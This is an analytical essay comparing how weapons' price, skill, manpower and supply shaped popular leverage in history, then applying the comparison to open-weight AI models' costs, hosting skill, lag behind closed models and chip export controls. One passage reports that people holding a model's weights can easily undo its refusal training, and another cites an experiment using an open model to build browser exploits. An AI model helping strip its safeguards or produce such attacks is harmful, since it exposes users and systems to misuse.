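A ruler's need for people gives those people leverage only under some conditions. Ukraine's government had to offer money for volunteers, but Louis XIV could chain the rowers he needed to their benches. Comparing such cases can help identify the conditions.

### Ten cases compared

The ratings below are rough and follow the same scale as the earlier table of five weapons.

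| Case | Unit price | Skill requirement | Manpower requirement | Supply control | Refusal | Revolt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athenian trireme crews, 411 BC | High | High | High | Medium | Crews rejected the oligarchs, and democracy returned | Threatened only |
| Convict galley rowers, from the 1540s | High | Low | High | High | Almost none | Almost none |
| English rebels with bows, 1381–1554 | Low | High | Medium | Low | Some London militia changed sides in 1554 | Promises that kings broke |
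| Japanese villagers with matchlocks, from 1637 | Low to medium | Low to medium | Low | Medium (disputed) | Protests over taxes, results unclear | Amakusa rebels destroyed |
| American colonists, 1775–83 | Low to medium | Low to medium | High | High, then medium | Secondary | Independence |
| Lozi subjects with the king's muskets, 1864–78 | Medium | Low to medium | Medium | High | No clear case | King overthrown, monarchy survived |
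| Luvale villagers with muskets, about 1900 | Medium | Low to medium | Medium | Medium | No clear case | Chiefs could not easily disarm them |
| Sanga rebels, 1891–99 | Medium | Low to medium | Medium | Medium | Ivory tribute almost stopped | Msiri weakened, then colonial rule |
| British conscripts, 1916–18 | Low | Low | Very high | High | Wider vote in 1918 | None |
| Afghan government soldiers, 2021 | High | Medium | High | Very high | Mass surrenders, but no say in the next government | None |

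Athens and Britain both needed a large share of their people to fight, but their weapons differed greatly in price. A rower would have needed more than sixteen years' pay to buy a trireme's hull, while a rifle was cheap by the standards of the First World War. Ordinary men kept or gained political rights in both places, which suggests that the price of the weapon mattered little. Britain's low rating for weapon cost is disputable, because the war also required heavy artillery and battleships. If those count, both cases involve expensive weapons, which Orwell associated with despotism, and his rule fits the evidence even less well.

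Triremes and convict galleys differed somewhat in the skill they required, but the main difference was that chained rowers could not refuse to row. A high manpower requirement therefore can't predict rights by itself, because the ruler has to need many people who are free to refuse.

The closest match for testing supply control is between the Lozi, whose kings monopolised imported muskets, and the Luvale, whose chiefs did not. But the Luvale chiefs were already weaker before the guns came, so political power may have determined who controlled the supply. Comparing the American colonists with the Amakusa rebels avoids this problem. Both fought with muskets and ran short of powder, but the Americans could import more by sea, while the Japanese rebels were trapped in a siege. This comparison has other problems, though, because the Americans also had many more people and an ocean between them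 and their ruler.

English and Japanese villagers both kept weapons at home, but the English needed years of practice to use theirs. English rebels won promises in 1381 and 1536, which was more than the Amakusa rebels got, so skill may have helped. The supply rating for Japan is the most disputed in the table. Perrin's account of a country that gave up guns would make it high, but Enomoto's count of village guns would make it lower.

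No pair of cases isolates manpower well. British conscripts and Japanese villagers both had fairly cheap, easy-to-use guns, and Britain needed millions of soldiers while the shoguns, at peace, needed few. But Britain also had factories, trade unions and an elected parliament. The conscription data are better evidence because they allow comparisons across many countries and years. They link extensions of the vote to wartime conscription.

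### A proposal and what would refute it

These comparisons suggest a proposal in three parts:

1. A ruler's dependence on many people who can refuse is the best predictor of political rights.
2. A supply of arms that the ruler can't cut off is the best predictor of how long armed resistance lasts.
3. Price and skill matter mostly through their effects on the ruler's dependence and the rebels' supply.

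The claim about rights would be wrong if governments that depended on many willing people extended rights no more often than governments in similar danger that relied on a few specialists or on forced labour. Corinth, which had many triremes but stayed an oligarchy, is a problem for the claim, and so are the Afghan soldiers of 2021, who refused to fight in large numbers and got only an amnesty. One reasonable answer is that the soldiers' refusal destroyed the government that needed them, so nobody was left to make a concession, and the Taliban needed them only to stop fighting. But this narrows the claim to rulers who still have time to bargain. The conscription data support only part of the claim, because they link conscription to the vote but not to transitions to democracy.

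The claim about supply would fail if rebels whose enemy could cut off their ammunition generally lasted as long as rebels with a secure source. The Sanga fit the claim only loosely. They had no dependable supply of powder, but some held out for about eight years on what they could capture or buy, and hunger ended the last siege.

Price and skill would deserve more weight if cheaper or easier-to-use weapons brought concessions where neither the ruler's dependence nor the rebels' supply had changed. Killicoat's link between cheap rifles and civil war doesn't show this, because it concerns whether wars start, not whether rebels win concessions. Skill fits the proposal less well than price does. English rebels could fight partly because they knew how to shoot and muster, which captured powder could not have taught them. The proposal can still partly explain this skill, since the Crown had encouraged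 the training because it needed archers.

### Foreign support for rebels

A foreign patron can free rebels from the ruler's control over supply, but the rebels then depend on the patron. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Stephan and Chenoweth tested whether campaigns with such help won more often. Their data cover 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government, expel a foreign occupier or secede. They recorded whether another state openly gave each campaign military or economic aid.

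Among 173 violent campaigns, the ratio of successes to failures was about 2.8 times as high with foreign support, after allowing for the type of government, the length of the conflict and several other factors. If 20 per cent of rebellions succeeded without support, for example, about 41 per cent would succeed with it. The evidence is not strong, since the result is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. International sanctions against the government had an effect of similar size, at the same level of significance.

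The measure of support leaves out secret aid, so a group that another state armed covertly could count as unsupported. If secret aid also helps, the estimated effect of support is too low. But governments may prefer to arm rebels who already look likely to win, which would make it too high.

The study is also better evidence about winning than about lasting. A patron can shorten a war by sending enough for a quick victory, or prolong it by sending just enough to avoid defeat. Stephan and Chenoweth found that longer violent campaigns were more likely to win limited concessions, such as local autonomy, but no more likely to achieve their full aims. They counted campaigns still under way in 2006 as failures, including the West Papuan resistance to Indonesia, which had by then lasted 42 years. For the claim about supply, that endurance would need explaining.

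The end of the Cold War provides a rough test because many rebels lost foreign support at about the same time. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, reports that state support for armed groups fell sharply when the Soviet Union broke up, and that only 8 per cent of violent campaigns have succeeded since 2010. But Chenoweth dates the decline in armed success from the 1970s, well before that support fell, whereas the 2008 article found that violent campaigns had become more effective during and after the Cold War. The article's estimates hold foreign support constant and the later figures do not, which may explain some of the disagreement. IGCC's *Protest and Change in an Undemocratic Moment* fits neither account entirely, as it describes armed resistance as more successful during the Cold War than later. It adds that most rebel victories lead to authoritarian government,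 so foreign weapons can bring down a ruler without bringing democracy.

### Leverage without weapons

The same research is better known for finding that nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. Chenoweth's update adds cases up to 2019 and puts the rates at 51 and 26 per cent among 565 campaigns that had ended. It uses a stricter time limit of one year from the campaign's peak.

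If these figures are roughly right, people can have a great deal of leverage without weapons. Stephan and Chenoweth explain the difference mainly by participation. More people will join a boycott than an armed band, and a regime finds it harder to justify shooting boycotters. Supporters of the regime also have less to fear from changing sides.

Violent and nonviolent campaigns seem to depend on different things. Among nonviolent campaigns, the ratio of successes to failures was about 46 times as high where large parts of the security forces stopped obeying orders, while foreign state support made no clear difference to full success. Violent campaigns benefited from foreign support, but not clearly from defections. This fits the proposal well, because it links unarmed success to people refusing orders and armed success to supply.

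The figure of 46 is tentative because it comes from only 94 campaigns and because the data include defections up to the end of a campaign, when some soldiers may have left a regime that was already falling. The study also found no statistically significant evidence that nonviolent methods made defections more likely.

Some nonviolent campaigns, such as Sunday demonstrations in a public square, withhold nothing that the government needs. According to Chenoweth, recent movements rely too much on demonstrations and neglect general strikes and stay-at-homes, which do more damage to the economy. In February 2020, hospital workers in Hong Kong went on strike to make the government close the border with mainland China, and it closed all but three crossings. There were far fewer strikers than protesters the year before, but the city could hardly do without hospital workers during an epidemic.

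Activists often use a simpler measure, the share of the population that turns out. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) describes Chenoweth's finding that authoritarian governments have almost always yielded when 3.5 per cent of the population took part in a campaign's peak event. Turnout is at best an indirect test of dependence, because it doesn't measure whether the government needed the participants for anything.

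East Timor fits the proposal badly. Indonesia invaded the former Portuguese colony in 1975, and the resistance, which had no state sponsor, fought from the mountains with weapons that Portuguese troops had left behind. By 1980 Indonesian forces had killed most of its commanders and destroyed about 80 per cent of its bases, yet some guerrillas were still active in 1999. Indonesia also needed little from the East Timorese, and paid more than 100,000 of its own citizens to settle there.

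Indonesia changed its position largely because of pressure from outside East Timor. From 1988 students and other activists organised protests timed for foreign visits. In 1991 Indonesian troops fired on a funeral procession and killed more than 200 people, and a British filmmaker recorded the shooting. The next year the American Congress cut off funds for training Indonesian officers. After a mostly nonviolent movement brought down President Suharto in 1998, his successor allowed a referendum, in which almost 80 per cent voted for independence. The East Timorese had little that Indonesia needed, but they could influence Indonesian citizens and foreign governments who had more of what it needed.

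### Falling success rates

Unarmed movements have become more common and less successful. Chenoweth counts 96 new nonviolent campaigns in 2010–19, compared with 60 in the previous decade, but since 2010 fewer than 34 per cent have succeeded. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s and 1.3 per cent after 2010. More than half of recent movements had a violent fringe, up from about a third. Organisers also rely more on social media, which helps them gather crowds quickly but makes it easier for the police to identify participants.

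The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab* page, from Chenoweth's own research group, gives a higher failure rate, with about 90 per cent of mass movements demanding democracy defeated since 2010. The other figure covers any campaign to remove a leader or win independence, so the page's narrower focus on democracy movements may explain some of the gap.

Ida Rudolfsen and Marianne Dahl of the Peace Research Institute Oslo, with two colleagues, studied autocracies from 1900 to 2019. Digi24's *De ce protestele masive nu mai aduc democrația* reports that they found a strong link between mass mobilisation and democracy only from the early 1980s to about the Arab Spring of 2011. Before the 1980s, protests made rulers more likely to fall, but dictatorships often replaced them, as in Ethiopia in 1974. Since 2011, the researchers have found no systematic link between mass mobilisation and even the fall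 of the regime, and they don't know why.

This is a serious problem for the claim that refusal brings rights. If refusal generally brings rights, it should have done so before 1980 too. A defender could say that rulers now need fewer people, or that today's protesters withhold less, but nobody in this debate has measured how much each ruler depended on the protesters.

### Doubts about the comparison

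A campaign that the police crush in its first week may never enter a dataset, and Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that this could bias theirs towards nonviolent success. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, re-examines their results with such missing cases in mind. If 53 of 100 recorded nonviolent campaigns succeeded, about 104 unrecorded failures would lower the success rate to 26 per cent, the rate for violent campaigns. More would be needed if the data also miss armed groups that failed early, which is likely because the main source for violent campaigns includes only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths. That threshold may also exclude some quick armed victories that killed few people.

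*How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein, 2026) makes a broader attack on *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011), the book that followed the article. Crabtree and Holbein argue that the book misreported some results in its own favour, and that others change under modest and reasonable changes to the statistical models. They conclude that the data give no clear basis for calling nonviolent campaigns substantially more effective, though they don't claim that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan published an erratum and 13 pages of corrected tables in April 2026. In August they defended their position in a working paper, which Chenoweth lists in *Data Projects* as "Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong". The size of the advantage is still in dispute, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on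 the two-to-one ratio.

Even an accurate ratio might reflect where people choose peaceful methods rather than how well those methods work. People may take up arms only when a regime is so brutal that strikes look hopeless, and such regimes are hard to beat by any method. Chenoweth replies that the advantage of peaceful methods remains after controlling for repression, military capacity and type of government. Crabtree and Holbein dispute, among other things, whether those controls are adequate.

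A government may also depend on some of its subjects and not others. In *Effective for Whom?*, Manekin and Mitts (2021) question whether the advantage of nonviolence extends to every ethnic group. *Resistance Is Not Futile* (2026) finds that campaigns made up only of excluded groups succeed less often than those made up only of privileged groups, but that minorities have still done better without violence than with it. If excluded groups hold fewer posts in the army and the civil service, they have less cooperation to withhold, which would help explain why their campaigns succeed less often.

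### Why the weapons are hard to separate

Four variables with three levels each can combine in 81 ways, and ten cases cover ten of them at most. The variables are also correlated. A ruler who must arm 100,000 men can't afford expensive guns or wait ten years for the men to train, so weapons for mass armies tend to be both cheap and easy to use. That makes it hard to tell whether the price, the ease of use or the size of the army gave ordinary people leverage.

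Rulers also choose weapons with revolt in mind, as Allen and Leeson argue about the kings who refused the longbow. If only secure kings dare to train their subjects as archers, a historian who counts revolts will find few where bows are common. The historian may conclude that the bow posed no threat to rulers, even if it would have brought down a weaker king. The same problem arises with manpower. Florence's rulers hired foreigners partly because they feared another rising by the citizen militia, so popular leverage helped reduce their need for citizen soldiers, which in turn weakened that leverage.

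Famous cases are also a poor sample. Historians write about Athens and the American Revolution because their outcomes were important, and write much less about provinces where people owned cheap guns and kept paying their taxes. Successful threats can go unrecorded, because if a king lowers a tax out of fear of his archers, chroniclers may attribute the cut only to his generosity.

The four variables leave out how well a weapon performs against the state's weapons, which might predict the outcome of revolts better than price or supply does. The defeat of the Norfolk rebels in 1549 fits that idea. Amakusa counts against it, since the villagers had much the same guns as the government's soldiers and still lost, although they were heavily outnumbered.

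## What is cheap about a cheap AI model

A copy of an open-weight AI model can cost nothing. On 29 October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that a compressed version runs on four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 processors, which are data-centre chips that hardly anyone owns. A person who downloads the weights still needs hardware to run them, much as a knight who received a warhorse still needed an estate to feed it.

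The hardware, each use of the model and the training of a rival all have prices of their own.

### Weights and licences

Free weights can still come with conditions. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, users may train the model further and use it commercially, but they need a separate licence from Mistral to offer it to others as a service. The company's previous large model had no such condition. According to rgb.ir's *Mistral Large 3*, the licence let people host that model and use it commercially "without asking anyone".

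The free licence is therefore most useful to people who own the hardware. Others must use a host's hardware, and the host may have to pay Mistral and pass on the cost.

### How much memory a model needs

To run at a useful speed, a model's weights have to fit in fast memory close to the processor. The calculation is simple:

memory for weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Each parameter is a weight, which developers often store in 16 bits, or two bytes. They can compress a model by rounding its parameters to 8 or 4 bits, though this may make its answers worse. Mistral (2026) gives Large 4's size as 1.05 trillion parameters. The table compares it with a hypothetical model of 30 billion parameters and shows how many 80-gigabyte chips each needs to hold its weights alone.

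| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 trillion parameters | 2,100 GB (27 chips) | 1,050 GB (14 chips) | 525 GB (7 chips) |
| 30 billion parameters | 60 GB (1 chip) | 30 GB (1 chip) | 15 GB (1 chip) |

The real 4-bit file is larger than this. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* puts it at about 610 gigabytes, which would take eight of these chips. It is probably larger because compressed files also store scaling factors and keep some parts of the model at higher precision. Four B200s have roughly 720 gigabytes between them, so they can hold the file with some room left over.

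A model also needs working memory. As it processes a document or conversation, it stores intermediate results for every token (a short piece of text, often about three-quarters of an English word). Longer texts take more memory, and a host serving many people at once needs a separate store for each of them.

No home computer that Apple sells can hold the official compressed version of Large 4. Lautier notes that the largest Mac Studio has 512 gigabytes of memory. Another developer, Unsloth, has compressed the weights to between 302 and 378 gigabytes, which would fit, by using about 2 bits per parameter. Nobody has published a measurement of how much worse this compression makes the model.

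The 30-billion-parameter model is much closer to Orwell's musket. At 4 bits it needs about 15 gigabytes, so it fits on a 24-gigabyte high-end gaming card and leaves some working memory. But a model's name is a poor guide to whether it will fit. Thunder Compute, which rents out processors, warns that on a 24-gigabyte card most of Mistral Small 4 has to go in the computer's slower main memory. Users report fewer than ten tokens a second, which is tolerable for an overnight job but too slow for a conversation.

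### Why "active" parameters don't reduce the memory

Large 4 uses 52 billion of its 1.05 trillion parameters at a time, about 5 per cent. It is a *mixture of experts*, a design that divides much of the model into separate blocks, called experts, and uses a few of them at each step. According to news.at, Large 4 has 128 experts, and each step uses four of them plus one that is always on.

Producing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for each active parameter, so Large 4 needs about 104 billion operations per token. A model of the same size that used every parameter would need 2.1 trillion, about twenty times as many.

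Using only some of the experts for each token doesn't reduce the memory the model needs, because the next token may need different ones. The computer can't predict far enough in advance which experts to load, and fetching them from a disk or from main memory each time would make the model very slow. All 128 therefore have to stay loaded, even though most are idle at any moment.

This design suits large hosts better than people running a model for themselves. When a data centre serves thousands of people at once, their requests use different experts, so most of the expensive memory is in use. A single user pays for the same memory and leaves most of it idle. Red Hat's *About Mistral 3 large language models* says the earlier Mistral Large 3 is efficient at scale but needs several processors, while smaller models with 3 to 14 billion parameters can run on one.

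### What each use costs

Most people avoid the hardware cost by paying a host for each use. Mistral charges $0.70 per million tokens sent to Large 4 and $2.10 per million tokens the model produces. A heavy user might send a million tokens a day, about the length of eight novels, and get back 200,000, which would cost $1.12.

If the same person instead rented four chips at a hypothetical price of $5 per chip per hour, the bill would be $480 a day, more than 400 times as much. Using a very large model is cheap for one person only because a company spreads the cost of the chips over many customers. A dissident who wants to keep her questions away from any company has to pay for the hardware herself, find people she trusts to share the cost, or settle for a smaller model.

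Difficult tasks can cost far more than a dollar. In one experiment listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received them. They succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Many small groups could afford that once or twice, but a government could afford it every day.

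### How fast prices fall

The price of a fixed level of AI ability has fallen very quickly, but estimates of how quickly vary widely. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared the price per token of models that reached the same test scores in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025). Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and score, with a median of 50. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, November 2025) compared the cost of running whole tests, which fell by a factor of only about 5 to 10 a year.

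Much of the difference comes from the number of tokens a model uses:

cost of a task = tokens used × price per token

Many newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. If the price of a token falls to a fiftieth but the new model uses ten times as many tokens, the cost of the task falls only to a fifth. For users, the cost of the task is the better measure. Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of better methods from that of cheaper chips and stronger competition, and attributed a fall of about a factor of 3 a year to better methods. That part of the fall should be the hardest to reverse, because the methods will still be known even if companies raise their prices.

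Price per token can understate or overstate how much cheaper one model is than another for the same completed tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, compares two Chinese open-weight models with closed models from the American company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 cost about 1.8 times as much as GLM-5.2 for the same number of tokens, but about 2.5 times as much for the same completed tasks ($15.17 against $6.12). Claude Opus 4.5 cost about 71 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro for the same number of tokens, but only about 45 times as much for the same completed tasks ($12.50 against $0.28).

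These task prices include only tasks that both models solved every time, so they leave out the harder work that the open model sometimes or always failed, where a low price per token is no help. They also use advertised prices, and AISI warns that real costs may differ because it ran the open models through other hosts.

Comparisons between open models have the same problem. Mistral reports that Large 4 does about as well as GLM-5.3 on a set of coding tests while using 47 per cent fewer tokens per task. A buyer who compared only the price per token would miss this difference.

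### What it costs to train a rival

Someone who downloads a model gets the result of its training for free but would have to pay to repeat that training. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. It gives much higher estimates for two closed American models from summer 2025, 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 5.0 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, but marks both as speculative.

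As a rough estimate, suppose a rented chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Training Kimi K2.5 would then have taken about 4 million chip-hours and cost about $8 million. GPT-5 would have cost about $92 million and Grok 4 almost $700 million. The true totals would be higher, because developers also pay for staff, data and failed experiments.

Kimi K2.5 nevertheless scored about the same as Grok 4 and GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Their scores were 148, 147 and 150 respectively, with overlapping margins of error. If the cost estimates are roughly right, catching up with a leader after six months costs a small fraction of what it costs to lead. Followers can use published methods and better software, and they may train partly on a leading model's answers, a practice called *distillation*.

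Most groups of citizens could not afford even the lower figure. Lautier reports that Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips, and news.at reports that the company raised €3 billion in September 2026. Users of an open-weight model can copy it perfectly, much as a village gunsmith could copy a flintlock, but to get a better model they have to wait for a company or a government to train one and give it away.

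### The skill needed to use, host and adapt a model

Almost anyone who can write a message can use a chatbot, so it appears to require even less skill than a crossbow. But users need some knowledge to ask for the right thing and to notice a wrong answer. AISI's tests included tasks that usually require a human expert with more than ten years' experience. The tests measured what a model could do in an environment that specialists had built, so they don't show that a beginner with the same model would succeed.

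Hosting a model takes more skill. Someone has to choose the hardware, install software to run the model and select the right settings. Prem AI's *How to Self-Host Mistral Large 3* warns that leaving out three of these settings makes the software divide text into tokens differently. The model then gives worse answers, and no error message appears. Prem AI is a vendor and may have an interest in making hosting sound hard, but others could easily check a fault this specific.

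Compression can cause problems that are just as hard to notice. Mistral found that the 4-bit version of Large 3 performed worse on inputs longer than about 64,000 tokens and advised people with long documents to use the 8-bit version. A user who tested the 4-bit version only on short questions would have no reason to suspect this.

Adapting a model by training it further on new examples takes even more skill and usually more memory. The ordinary method stores about 16 bytes for each parameter during training, because it tracks how each one is changing. For a 30-billion-parameter model, that is 480 gigabytes, 32 times what the compressed model needs to run. Other methods use less memory by leaving the original weights alone and training a small set of extra ones, which can let the job fit on a single chip. The person doing it still needs suitable examples and a way to test whether the model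 has improved.

Hosting and adapting are technical skills, like gunnery, so a group needs only a few people who have them. One person can even adapt a model, including by removing its safeguards, and publish the new weights for everyone else. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious requests about cyberattacks, but AISI notes that people with access to a model's weights can often easily undo its training to refuse.

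A ruler can also hire engineers, usually more easily than his opponents can, because he can pay them openly and they don't have to hide. But he has to outbid more people than he did with gunners, because a volunteer in another country can publish an adapted model that the ruler's opponents can download.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the lag of open-weight models in months. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives a clear definition. If an open model comes out on date *D* with a score of *S*, and *T* is the first date on which any closed model scored at least *S*, then

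lag = D − T

By this measure GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June 2026, when it matched a closed OpenAI model on an index of general ability. Using its own index, Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since January, or 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and about 7 points, so the gap had not narrowed.

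The lag is longer on some skills. AISI gave models 70 short cybersecurity tasks, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025, so on its tests the lag was shrinking. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind on a different set of cybersecurity tests. It also found a lag of about 7 months in working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture.

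All of these figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't see, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a lag of four months would be nearly eight. One explanation is that developers tune their models to well-known tests. The post adds that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because researchers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosts, and some hosts run them badly.

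Most people also can't run the best open models at home. In August 2025 Epoch AI reported that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best AI from a year or less earlier. Someone with a gaming computer may therefore be up to a year behind on these tests, while someone who can pay for a large open model is four to seven months behind.

### Whether a few months matter

The four-month lag seems short if what matters is what people can do with a model. Breech-loading rifles, by comparison, took decades to spread. A union that wants to translate leaflets, check a contract or analyse a government budget only needs a model good enough for the job. It loses little if a ministry has a better one, and in a few months it will probably have something as good as the ministry has now. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 and Kimi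 K3 can already do much of the coding and other work behind Anthropic's revenue of over $65 billion a year.

In a direct contest, however, each side needs to do better than the other. If a government uses the newest model to find and repair weaknesses in its computers, an attacker using a model a few months older may find none left to exploit. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. This is close to Orwell's condition that a simple weapon helps the weak only while there is no answer to it. A four-month lead could give the stronger side time to produce an answer before the weaker side gets the weapon.

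A lag in months can also hide a growing difference in ability. If the leading models start improving twice as fast and the lag stays at four months, the gap in ability doubles. When GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index that yaroslavvb used, the best closed model scored 60, a gap of nine points no matter how recently other closed models had scored 51. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. In Mistral's own comparison, human graders preferred code from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to code from Large 4 on 78 per cent of prompts, which suggests that the difference is noticeable in everyday work.

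The ruler may have an advantage even if both sides use the same free model. If an opposition group has eight chips and the interior ministry has 8,000, the ministry can run a thousand times as many copies. A low price also helps the side that buys in bulk, as with the Kalashnikov.

How much this advantage matters depends on the job. A ministry that wants to read every citizen's messages needs a huge number of copies of the model, and so does one that has to check all its own software for flaws. An attacker may need to find only one flaw, and a journalist may need to understand only one leaked document. Eight chips could be enough for either, if they can keep the chips running.

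## Who can cut off the users of open-weight models

A person who owns enough chips and has a copy of a model's weights can keep using both even if every supplier refuses to deal with her, because weights don't wear out and chips, like rifles, fail slowly. But her access to rented chips and new models ends when the supplier stops providing them, as Msiri's supply of gunpowder did.

The table follows the supply chain from chip design to the release of the next model. The market shares for manufacturing and cloud rental are from 2025.

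| Stage | Main suppliers | Who can refuse service | What the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, with more than half of data-centre graphics processors; AMD, Google, Huawei | The designer, the US government | Chips already bought |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC of Taiwan, with about 70 per cent of contract chipmaking | The manufacturer, the US and Taiwanese governments | Chips already bought |
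| Cloud rental | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, with a little over 60 per cent between them | The host, any government it must obey | Files copied elsewhere |
| Hosting of weights | Hugging Face, with over three million models | The site, the model's developer, governments | Weights already downloaded |
| Electricity | Usually one local grid | The grid company, the user's own government | Whatever a generator or solar panels can supply |
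| New models | Chinese developers such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek; Mistral | The developer, its government | Older models |

### Chip design and manufacture

Nvidia can choose its customers when it has more orders than chips. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) reports that the company acknowledged allocating chips to the customers it thought would use them soonest. American officials have also asked whether it favours buyers who use only its products. AMD and Google offer rival processors, but much AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's own programming system, so changing supplier takes work as well as money.

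Manufacturing is even more concentrated. TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory these processors need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Each of these stages is a chokepoint, because a new supplier would need years to catch up.

The US government can use these chokepoints to cut companies off from their manufacturers, even in friendly countries, because it claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. Since November 2026, chip factories anywhere have needed an American licence to deliver certain advanced chips if the designer lacks American approval or authorisation. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that designers based in Israel cannot qualify as authorised, so those without approval face immediate disruption.

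### American controls on chips for China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but has changed the limits several times. In January 2026 it began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip case by case. According to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), sellers had to certify that American buyers had enough chips and that an American laboratory had tested the product. They also faced a 25 per cent tariff. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

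Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s to China, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. It still earned $2.4 billion in the three months to October from selling less advanced chips to the region. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach three tougher measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

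Another bill, the Match Act, would press American allies to stop selling China the equipment it needs to make its own chips. An earlier version would also have stopped ASML's employees from maintaining some machines already in China. Under the current version, they would need American permission to maintain them, which would give the United States a hold over Chinese factories similar to the one it had over the Afghan air force.

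China has more time and money to find substitutes than the Afghans had. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes Huawei's Ascend 910C as slower than Nvidia's best chips but increasingly good enough for Chinese companies and government bodies. Some officials in Washington supported H200 sales because they thought a complete ban would speed up Chinese chip development. Chinese officials considered letting companies import H200s only if they also bought domestic processors. France similarly reorganised saltpetre production at home after losing its Indian supply, though advanced chips are much harder to make.

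### Locating chips and licensing them

Export controls have little effect once a chip has reached the wrong buyer. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that American authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export law.

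The third measure attached to the defence bill, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to check where exported chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists possible methods, including inspections, statements by companies and signals from the chips. The semiconductor industry's association called the requirements potentially infeasible. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

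On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets them prove to American officials which chips they have and where they are. It already covers more than 100,000 processors. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the software only reads data from the chips and sends it to Nvidia. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, since the user may be in another country.

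Inspections also have weaknesses. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a March version of the bill provided for "periodic" inspections, which might give a smuggler time to move chips before the inspectors arrived. That version also gave the government up to a year to introduce the inspections. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but quotes the bill's wording on both points.

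None of this would let anybody switch off a chip. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Foster plans to go further next year, with a bill requiring licences to operate advanced processors. Each processor would have to verify its licence before going online. This would affect owners far more than a ban on new sales, because they would still have their chips but could use them only while somebody kept renewing the licences.

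### Rented chips

A cloud company can cut off a customer much faster than an arms supplier can, because the customer never has the hardware. Microsoft restricted customers' services in at least two cases in 2025, and its part in a third is disputed:

- **Nayara Energy.** In July the European Union imposed sanctions on this Indian oil refiner, which is partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft. Microsoft suspended its services, including email. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored them within about a week.
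- **An Israeli military unit.** In September Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Journalists had reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls there, and some Microsoft employees had protested.
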